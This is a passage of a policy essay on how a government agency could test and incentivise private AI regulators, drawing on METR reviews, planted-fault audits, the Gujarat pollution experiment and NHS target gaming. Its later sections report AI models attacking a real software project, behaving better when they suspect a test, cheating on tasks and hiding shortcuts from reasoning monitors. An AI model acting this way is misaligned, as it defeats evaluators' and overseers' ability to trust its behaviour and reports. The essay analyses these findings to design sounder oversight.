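METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it based the rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available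 was a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them to clarify, four moved to the lowest answer and one never directly answered. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including months of public use without a credible report of the model automating such research. An agency judging safety cases would have to decide in advance how to treat a case whose conclusion is probably right but whose argument doesn't support it. Failing the case seems better, since the same argument could be used to defend a wrong conclusion next time.

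The public version of the August report left out how close the estimated speed-up was to two. It said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than putting it below two. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains.

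In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 for October, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold was in the middle of this range, so waiting for conclusive data could have taken a long time. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

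Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR had less freedom in earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A company may have good reasons to keep such evidence from its competitors, but they don't apply to a licensing agency, which would need to see everything the assessors saw.

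### Who should build the model

A private regulator shouldn't control the probability estimate on which its licence depends. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low figures, and a regulator has the same reason. It could do so without lying. In a tree that multiplies the probabilities of five steps, lowering each by 30% cuts the result to about a sixth of its original value, and each reduction could pass as a reasonable difference of opinion.

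Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a separate assessor. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. This makes it harder to aim for a particular total, provided the assessors don't all depend on the same company for their fees. A regulator that can choose among outside assessors can still get a low estimate. Suppose the estimates of honest assessors typically differ from the middle one by a factor of three. A regulator that asked five of them and submitted the lowest estimate would, on average, report a little over a quarter of the middle figure.

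The agency could build the whole model itself. It would have intelligence that the companies lack about how many people are trying to carry out attacks and what they can do. But it would know much less about the AI systems, and Koessler and colleagues expect that even checking companies' estimates would take a lot of effort and expertise. Jackson and colleagues leave open who should build such models and who should validate them, though they want independent evaluation and permanent institutions to keep the models up to date.

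Splitting the work seems most practical. The agency would be responsible for the tree and supply the figures on attackers. Clients would have to hand over their test results. Assessors chosen and paid by the agency would estimate the remaining steps without seeing the total. Each private regulator could challenge any input, including those used for its rivals.

Using one model for everybody would also make comparisons between regulators more reliable than judgments about whether each one met the limit. As with precursor events, an error that affected all clients equally could let every regulator pass when it should have failed, but it wouldn't change their ranking.

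Even so, an agency that revoked a licence because of the final number would struggle to defend the decision in court, since the regulator could always find an expert who preferred a different input. A decision based on the assumptions behind that number would be easier to defend. For example, if a regulator's safety case relies on its inspectors finding nine out of ten dangerous flaws, the agency can plant some flaws and count how many they find.

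## Testing the regulator directly with repeat inspections and planted faults

A test with planted flaws measures how well a regulator inspects. The result doesn't depend on how dangerous the regulator's clients are, and the agency doesn't have to wait for an accident to get it.

The share of products a regulator passes, which regulators already report, is a poor guide to the quality of its inspections. Suppose regulators A and B each inspect 100 AI products and pass 95. Ten of A's products have a serious flaw, and A finds five of them. Five of B's products have one, and B finds them all. Their pass rates are the same, but A has approved five dangerous products and B has approved none. A high pass rate can mean that the products are safe or that the regulator is lenient. The detection rate, the share of flawed products the regulator catches, helps distinguish the two, and here it is 50% for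 A and 100% for B.

The agency can't calculate a detection rate from a regulator's own records, because they leave out whatever the regulator missed. It needs another source of information about faults, and there are four ways to get one:

| Method | What the agency does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check | Sends an independent inspector to repeat some of the regulator's inspections | Both inspectors may miss the same faults |
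| Blind duplicate audit | Has two regulators inspect the same product, neither knowing about the other | The same, and a regulator sees a rival's client from the inside |
| Seeded defect | Puts known faults into a product and counts how many the regulator finds | The agency can plant only faults it has thought of |
| Covert test | Sends a product with seeded defects through an ordinary inspection | The disguise is expensive and may fail |

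Repeat inspections work like the capture–recapture studies of workplace injuries. If inspector C finds 40 faults, inspector D finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, then C found 80% of D's faults and D found 60% of C's. Both percentages probably overstate the share of all faults each inspector finds, because two inspectors tend to find the same easy ones. Planted faults avoid this problem because the agency knows the full list.

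### How many faults to plant

A regulator that finds 30 of 40 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the regulator could be mediocre or fairly good. The agency would need about 62 planted faults per regulator to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that finds 90% of faults from one that finds 70%. It would need about 199 per regulator to have the same chance of distinguishing 90% from 80%.

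Checking one regulator against a fixed pass mark takes fewer planted faults. If the agency plants 40 faults and requires the regulator to find at least 33, a regulator with a true detection rate of 90% will fail about one time in 24, and one with a true rate of 70% will pass about one time in 18. A regulator with a true rate of 80% will pass a little under half the time, so the agency should retest any regulator that scores close to the mark before taking action on its licence.

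A score of 36 out of 40 is about 100 times as likely from the 90% regulator as from the 70% one, while twenty years without a catastrophe favoured the strict regulator by only 1.2 to 1. But the score is evidence only about inspection, so the agency still has to assume that better inspection prevents catastrophes.

### What the pass mark should cover

A regulator could find every planted fault by rejecting every product, so the agency also has to include products without known faults and limit how many of them the regulator may reject. China's refusal test similarly includes questions a model should answer.

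Severe faults need a separate rule, since a regulator might find 36 minor faults and miss the four that could kill people. If that rule required a perfect score on ten severe faults, a regulator that finds 90% of such faults would pass only 35% of the time. A perfect score on ten would also be weak evidence of a high detection rate. By the rule of three, the regulator would have to find about 60 severe faults without a miss for the agency to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%.

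The agency also has to decide which harms and products the inspection covers. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) reports that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A high detection rate within that scope would not have fixed this.

### Cars that are meant to fail

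US vehicle inspection programs have used covert tests for decades. Many drivers must take their cars to a licensed station for an emissions test, and the station may want to pass cars that should fail to keep its customers happy. The federal regulation *§ 51.363 Quality assurance* (eCFR) requires these programs to send in undercover cars "set to fail". The cars must cover a full range of malfunctions, and the program must have enough cars and drivers to rotate so that stations don't recognise them. The auditors must themselves be audited at least once a year.

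eCFR's *§ 51.366 Data analysis and reporting* comes close to requiring a published detection rate, because each program must then report how many of its covert tests ended in a false pass and how many inspectors and stations it suspended as a result.

The minimum is roughly one covert visit per inspector per year. One visit is weak evidence about any individual, because an inspector who misses 30% of faulty cars will still pass a single test 70% of the time. But a company with 200 inspectors would produce 200 results, enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. A private AI regulator would be like the company, so the agency could judge it well while knowing little about its individual staff.

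The minimum fine for a first offence of gross neglect is only $100 or five times the inspection fee, whichever is greater, according to J. J. Keller's *§ 51.364 Enforcement against contractors, stations and inspectors*. An inspector who tests 1,000 cars a year and meets one undercover car would risk about 10 cents a test at the $100 minimum, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of suspension.

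### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that checking inspectors can reduce harm comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

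Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
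- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants that had stayed in the old system. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported nearly 85% within them, so 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

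The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the old system reported breaches about 35% as often as the back-checkers found them, which is a rough measure of their detection rate. In the new system, the figure was about 86%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

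Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings from plants in the old system make the effect look bigger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

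The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. How the regulator responded to violations probably explains the small increase. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to clean up than the others.

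Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the contribution of the back-checks is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. They also argue that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive, since plants that could choose their auditor would still give business to one known for leniency. That is a serious problem for a regulatory market, where clients choose their regulator. The threat of losing a licence would have to outweigh the business that leniency brings in, and the experiment did not test whether it can.

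The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits. The system has partly survived. Since 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The two-year experiment was too short to show whether these back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

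### Who checks the checker

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines a selection of each large accounting firm's audits of American companies every year. It records a serious deficiency when the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts, even if those accounts were correct.

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the "Big Four" firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share with serious deficiencies as 5% for Deloitte, 5% for EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. These differences are too small to rank the firms reliably, because even if KPMG and Deloitte were equally good, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear about one time in five. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, too far above the Big Four's to be explained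 by chance. But the PCAOB chooses most audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe a firm's ordinary work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the industry's view, stresses that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, which EY attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical, because the earlier trend pointed to a 2025 rate of 14% to 17%. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the inspection reports came out months later than the year before. Firms can challenge draft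 findings in private, so the PCAOB may have removed some. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and EY's explanation may be right.

The dispute shows that a back-check can be as ambiguous as a pass rate, since fewer deficiencies may mean better audits or a more lenient inspector. Planted faults partly solve this problem, because the number of faults is fixed before anyone has a reason to change it. An AI agency could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many remained after the regulator challenged them. Outsiders could then see whether the second number fell while the first held steady.

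### Back-checking AI regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose random audits of bank transactions, which would measure how much money laundering gets past the regulator. That amount depends partly on how many criminals use the bank. Officials can also calculate the regulator's detection rate by comparing the audit findings with its records. If an audit finds 50 laundered transactions and the regulator had already flagged 40 of them, its detection rate is 80%.

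A government team could also test a regulator by making, say, 40 mock attacks on its clients' systems. The team would record separately whether the safeguards stopped each attack and whether the regulator noticed it, because a client with excellent security could block every attack even if its regulator noticed none of them.

For advanced AI models, a government institute could repeat some of a regulator's tests. If the regulator reported ten dangerous answers to 500 questions and the institute got 30 from the same questions, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The institute would need to test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on. Gujarat's back-checkers could return after ten days because a factory's boiler changes slowly, but an AI company may update its model in that time, so clients would have to keep a copy of every version that a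 regulator inspects.

The share of inspections to repeat should depend on how many the regulator conducts. If a regulator of hiring software falsified ten reports in a year, repeating a random 20% of its inspections would miss all ten only about one time in nine. If a regulator inspected five frontier models a year and falsified every report, a 20% check would miss all five one year in three, so the institute should repeat all five inspections.

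Researchers have already tested evaluators on models with planted flaws. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find the problem. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only put questions to the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. One flaw and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that access could affect a regulator's score as much as skill does. The agency should therefore test a regulator with the same level of access that the regulator gets to its clients' models. Otherwise the score will not reflect how well it performs in real inspections.

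### Cost and secrecy

Planting flaws in software probably takes little work compared with looking for them. If a thorough evaluation takes five people four weeks, testing a regulator on 40 models with one flaw each would take about 16 person-years. The agency could cut that to about three by planting five flaws in each of eight models. But a team that investigates a model badly may miss all five, so results from the same model would not be independent. If their correlation were 0.2, the 40 flaws would provide about as much information as 22 flaws in separate models.

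Somebody also has to pay for the repeat inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would collect fees from AI companies that opt in, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Pooled fees and neutral assignment were two of the four parts of the Gujarat system. In a regulatory market, the agency could use the same arrangement for back-checkers only. Clients would still choose their regulators, but neither they nor the regulators could choose who repeated the inspection.

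Back-checkers would see unreleased models and trade secrets, and a rival regulator would profit from finding fault. Both are reasons to prefer a government institute for the job. The agency would also have to guard its test material. A model deliberately modified to help with biological weapons would be dangerous if it leaked, and a list of planted flaws would be useless once regulators had seen it. For the most dangerous capabilities, the agency could plant a harmless stand-in, such as a model that reveals a made-up secret recipe when a user asks in a particular way.

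### Flaws nobody thought to plant

Planted faults represent failures that somebody already knows about. If a regulator finds 90% of familiar flaws but only 40% of new kinds, and a fifth of real flaws are new, its true detection rate is 80%. An agency that plants only familiar flaws would record 90%. The agency could reduce this error by adding flaws discovered after a product's release to the set it plants, and by paying outside researchers to invent new ones. Back-checks also help because they look for real flaws, though a back-checker may miss the same ones as the regulator.

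Regulators may also recognise the tests. A regulator that normally finds 60% of flaws would score 80% if it recognised half of the tests and found every flaw in those. A test car is easy to disguise among thousands of ordinary cars, but a test model is much harder to disguise when a regulator has two clients and knows what each is building. The agency would need a client's help to slip in an altered model, and the client might warn the regulator.

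Finding a flaw is also of little use if nobody fixes it. A separate experiment in Gujarat increased the number of inspections, and plants' compliance improved only modestly. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. An AI regulator that finds 90% of flaws but gets clients to fix only half of those would remove 45% of all flaws. One that finds 70% and gets nine-tenths of them fixed would remove 63%.

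At stations that both test and repair cars, the vehicle inspection rules require an undercover driver to bring in a faulty car at least once a year. If the car fails the emissions test, the driver has to pay for the repair and have it tested again. An AI agency could similarly wait a few months after a regulator reports a flaw, then test the client's current product to see whether the flaw is still there.

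## How regulators and their clients can game a target

An inspector who knows which flaws the licensing agency tends to plant as tests can learn to find those and little else. The inspector's score goes up, but just as many dangerous products get through. This is gaming, which means improving the measured figure without improving the result it stands for, or while making that result worse. Honest mistakes also make incident counts too low, but gaming needs a motive, and private regulators would have one because their licences depend on the figures.

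### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe three forms of gaming that were common in Soviet industry.

A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's performance. The economist Alec Nove observed in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a great success would bring a harder plan. A private AI regulator might be able to cut its clients' incidents from 100 a year to 60, but if the agency would then make 60 the new limit, the regulator does better to stop at 95.

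A threshold effect appears when everyone faces the same limit. The worst performers have to improve, but the best can get worse without exceeding it. A regulator with 40 incidents against a limit of 100 could save money by letting the number rise to 90.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something the target leaves out. Soviet factories met their quotas by neglecting quality. During Britain's 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many doctors' surgeries had stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead in order to meet the government's target of seeing patients within 48 hours.

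Reducing threshold effects can make ratchet effects worse. If the agency bases each regulator's limit on that regulator's own record, the good ones can't slip, but they have a reason to hold back improvements that would tighten their next limit. England partly avoided this problem with its limits on waiting for planned hospital treatment. In 2000 the government announced that the longest permitted wait would fall in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. Because these limits were set in advance, hospitals couldn't loosen a later one by holding back. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) adds that hospitals also had less to gain from letting patients wait until just under one year's limit, since those patients would soon breach the next. An AI agency could set a similar schedule if it knew roughly how fast its regulators could improve.

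### Why effort follows the measure

A target can distort people's work even when everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a mathematical model of people who divide their effort among several tasks. If their employer can measure only some of the tasks, rewarding those more strongly draws effort away from the others. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, even if the available measure is accurate.

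Suppose a regulator divides 100 hours of inspectors' time a week between chatbots' false statements and weapons advice, and the agency can count only the false statements. Suppose the harm prevented in each area grows with the square root of the hours spent, because inspectors find the easiest problems first. An even split prevents √50 + √50, or 14.1 units of harm. If the agency rewards only work on false statements, and the regulator moves to 90 hours on those and 10 on weapons advice, the measured result improves by 34%, but the total harm prevented falls by 11%, to √90 + √10, or 12.6 units. The reward might also persuade the regulator to pay for more hours, but with a 90:10 split it would need 125 hours a week to prevent as much harm as the even split did with 100.

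In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak incentives are better when important work goes unmeasured. This is a problem for a regulatory market, because the threat of losing a licence is a very strong incentive.

### The eight-minute ambulance

In the early 2000s, England's health service combined targets with what Bevan and Hood call "terror". The government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance service, based on about 50 measures, with a few key targets mattering most. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

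One key target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000, before the ratings, some services managed only 40%. In 2002–03, after the target became part of the ratings, the worst service reported nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, a government inspectorate, examined the recorded response times. If records are honest, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. The inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of services. A service that reached 70% of calls within eight minutes and another 10% in the ninth could hit the target by changing the recorded times for half of the calls in the ninth minute.

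Ambulance services could also improve their figures without altering any recorded times. They decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. They also started the clock at different moments. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, so that ambulances reached more people in time overall but rural patients waited longer.

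An AI agency could look for similar spikes in its own data, such as a cluster of financial losses just below the level at which a company must report them. A cluster of incident reports on the last permitted day would be weaker evidence of gaming, since honest people also file close to deadlines.

### Four hours in the emergency department

Another target limited visits to hospital emergency departments to four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

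In 2004–05, hospitals officially recorded 96% of visits as lasting no more than four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported such a short visit. Some patients may have misremembered. The survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, so part of the improvement seems to have been real.

Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

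The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe came from output distortion. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

### Evidence that patients did wait less

The English targets also brought benefits. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, and only England then adopted targets backed by strong sanctions. Propper and colleagues compared how waits for planned hospital treatment changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days.

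English hospitals achieved this while admitting 11% more planned patients than the Scottish trend would predict. Propper and colleagues found no sign that the hospitals sent patients home sooner, treated fewer emergencies or had more deaths. Hospitals manipulated their lists by suspending or removing some patients. But the study measured each wait from the decision to admit a patient to the day of admission, so a suspension alone could not have shortened the measured wait.

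Much of the 13-day difference arose because waits grew in Scotland, while the English average fell only a little. The result therefore depends on whether English waits would also have grown without targets. That seems likely, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed much the same path as in Scotland. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), which Bevan co-wrote after documenting the gaming, compared England with Wales and also found that the targets reduced waiting. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) was another comparison with Scotland. Its results varied between published and unpublished data, but England did better in both.

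These findings are compatible with the evidence of gaming because they cover planned treatment, where the date of an operation is hard to fake, rather than ambulance times. The checks on quality also relied heavily on death rates, which would not reveal that people had gone blind. A licensing agency would need both to measure the benefit and to search for altered records.

### How common falsification is

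The Audit Commission spot-checked waiting figures at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three (7%). The National Audit Office had already found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In five of those cases, the changes came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

School tests provide a cheating rate from a much larger sample. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for Chicago classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. It estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of primary school classes each year, and found that relatively small changes in incentives had a large effect on the rate. A private regulator with a licence worth millions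 would have more at stake than most teachers.

### Why the people in charge may not look

Officials who announce a target also want to report success. If a licensing agency says that its regulators have cut crashes by 30%, it has little to gain from auditing the data. Few people will notice if the audit confirms the figure, but if it finds false records, the agency will have to withdraw its announcement and explain why it renewed the licences.

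Bevan and Hood suspect that this kind of thinking was behind the failure to audit the English health figures systematically. They call it a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Soviet officials answered for the same figures as the factories they supervised, and they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood 2006) draws on documents and interviews with senior British officials, and identifies all three Soviet forms of gaming in Britain's wider system of targets.

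A private regulator has even less reason to look closely for incidents, because each one it records counts against its licence and may also cost its client a fine. Both are better off if nobody finds the incident, or if they agree to call it minor. Results should therefore be audited by a body that gains nothing from good figures, such as a national audit office that reports to the legislature.

### Tuning, relabelling and splitting

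An AI company that knows a test's questions can train its model on them. The model might then refuse 99% of the dangerous questions in the test but only 80% of similar questions worded differently. If a regulator helps its clients prepare, all their scores could rise at once without a matching improvement in safety.

Companies can also relabel incidents. State laws on frontier AI already exclude deception during tests designed to provoke it from what counts as an incident, so a developer has a reason to describe a troubling event as part of such a test. The developer can cite the model's own reasoning as an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the British test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.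 The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of failure despite that reasoning, and a licence could include the same rule.

A company can game a target by splitting its product into several smaller ones if the agency sets a separate limit for each. Under the earlier rule for driverless cars, a fleet that drives 50 million miles fails if it has more than 90 crashes. A product that drives only five million miles would need a limit of about 12 crashes to make the same allowance for bad luck. A 50-million-mile fleet with 110 crashes would fail, but if the company split it into ten products with five million miles and 11 crashes each, they would all pass. The agency can prevent this by adding up the results for everything a regulator oversees. It would also have to stop clients from moving a risky feature into a product that the target doesn't cover.

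### Models that notice the test

A model may recognise a test even if nobody has trained it on the questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

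A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The change may not always be for the better. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind research in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle.

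A small experiment suggests how far a model's awareness of being tested could distort a comparison. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour.

| | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
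| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the older model cheats almost eight times as often as the newer one. Without it, the older model cheats only 1.7 times as often. These results are very tentative, because the experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison. But an agency that used only openly labelled tests could overestimate a newer model's improvement in the same way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree over whether better training or test awareness explains it.

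Training can also spoil a measure by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad behaviour. Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

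Nobody at Google was trying to game a target. The company uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A licensing agency could recreate the problem by limiting how often clients' models mention bad behaviour, because the easiest way to comply would be to train the models not to mention it.

### Making a target harder to game

Bevan and Hood suggest leaving some details of a target uncertain until after performance is measured. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what speed triggers it. An AI agency could publish a list of ten harms and, at the end of each year, draw three by lot to score. A regulator that neglected one of the ten would have a 30% chance of being caught in any year and a 66% chance over three years. But the lottery covers only harms that the agency can measure,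 so harms that are hard to measure, such as weapons advice, might still receive too little attention.

Changing the questions doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Data from ordinary use are better for this purpose, and somebody other than the regulator or its client should collect them. In English emergency departments, patients' own accounts of their waits provided such data. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) calls for outside evaluators with deep, lasting access to AI developers, so that they can verify claims about how a model behaved in training and in the company's internal use. Even careful outsiders will miss things. AISI describes its count of models' attempts to cheat on its tests as a lower bound, because its monitor may overlook some.

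Using several measures makes it harder to improve one figure at the expense of everything else. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to find misbehaviour, and explains the limits of each. But the measures have to cover the harms that matter. England's hospital star ratings used about 50 measures, yet one study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its intensive care. More measures also produce more false alarms. If a good regulator has a 4% chance of failing each of ten independent measures by bad luck, it will fail at least one about one year in three.

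The earlier deterrence calculation also applies to penalties for misreporting. Suppose each recorded incident costs a regulator $100,000 by putting its licence at greater risk, and a hidden incident has a 5% chance of being discovered. The regulator then gains financially from hiding incidents unless discovery costs it more than $2 million. If the chance of discovery were 50%, that threshold would fall to $200,000. In-person visits could raise the chance of discovery. Bevan and Hood cite research finding that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff.

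Publishing a threshold helps cheats stay just below it. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Secret criteria are still hard to defend, because an honest regulator needs to know the rules in order to follow them. It can't plan its inspections around a secret limit or easily challenge a decision based on one. Officials could also choose a measure afterwards to punish a regulator they disliked.

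The agency could reduce this unfairness by publishing the full list of harms, the limits and the lottery rules in advance, and by publishing the test questions after it has used them. It would keep only the draw and the current questions secret. If it also tries unannounced measures, a bad result on one of them should lead to an inspection, not directly to the loss of a licence.

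## Paying private regulators according to results

Revoking a licence is a crude response to a bad year, because a private regulator could lose its whole business over one incident above the limit, while a rival just within the limit loses nothing. A licensing agency can adjust payments more gradually. It could charge every client a levy and use the money to pay regulators more when their clients cause less harm than expected, and less when they cause more.

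Governments have decades of experience with payments like these for electricity and water companies.

### Cost-plus, price caps and output incentives

Most utilities are local monopolies, so a public regulator decides what they may charge. Under cost-plus regulation, which Americans call cost-of-service regulation, the regulator sets prices to cover the company's costs plus a fair return on investment. If the company saves $10 million, the regulator lowers its prices at the next review, so the company has little reason to look for savings.

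A price cap instead fixes prices or revenue several years ahead and lets the company keep what it saves. The CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary* describes the current controls on 16 water companies in England and Wales, which run from 2025 to 2030. But a company under a cap can also save money by neglecting repairs. Similarly, a private AI regulator keeps whatever it saves by inspecting less.

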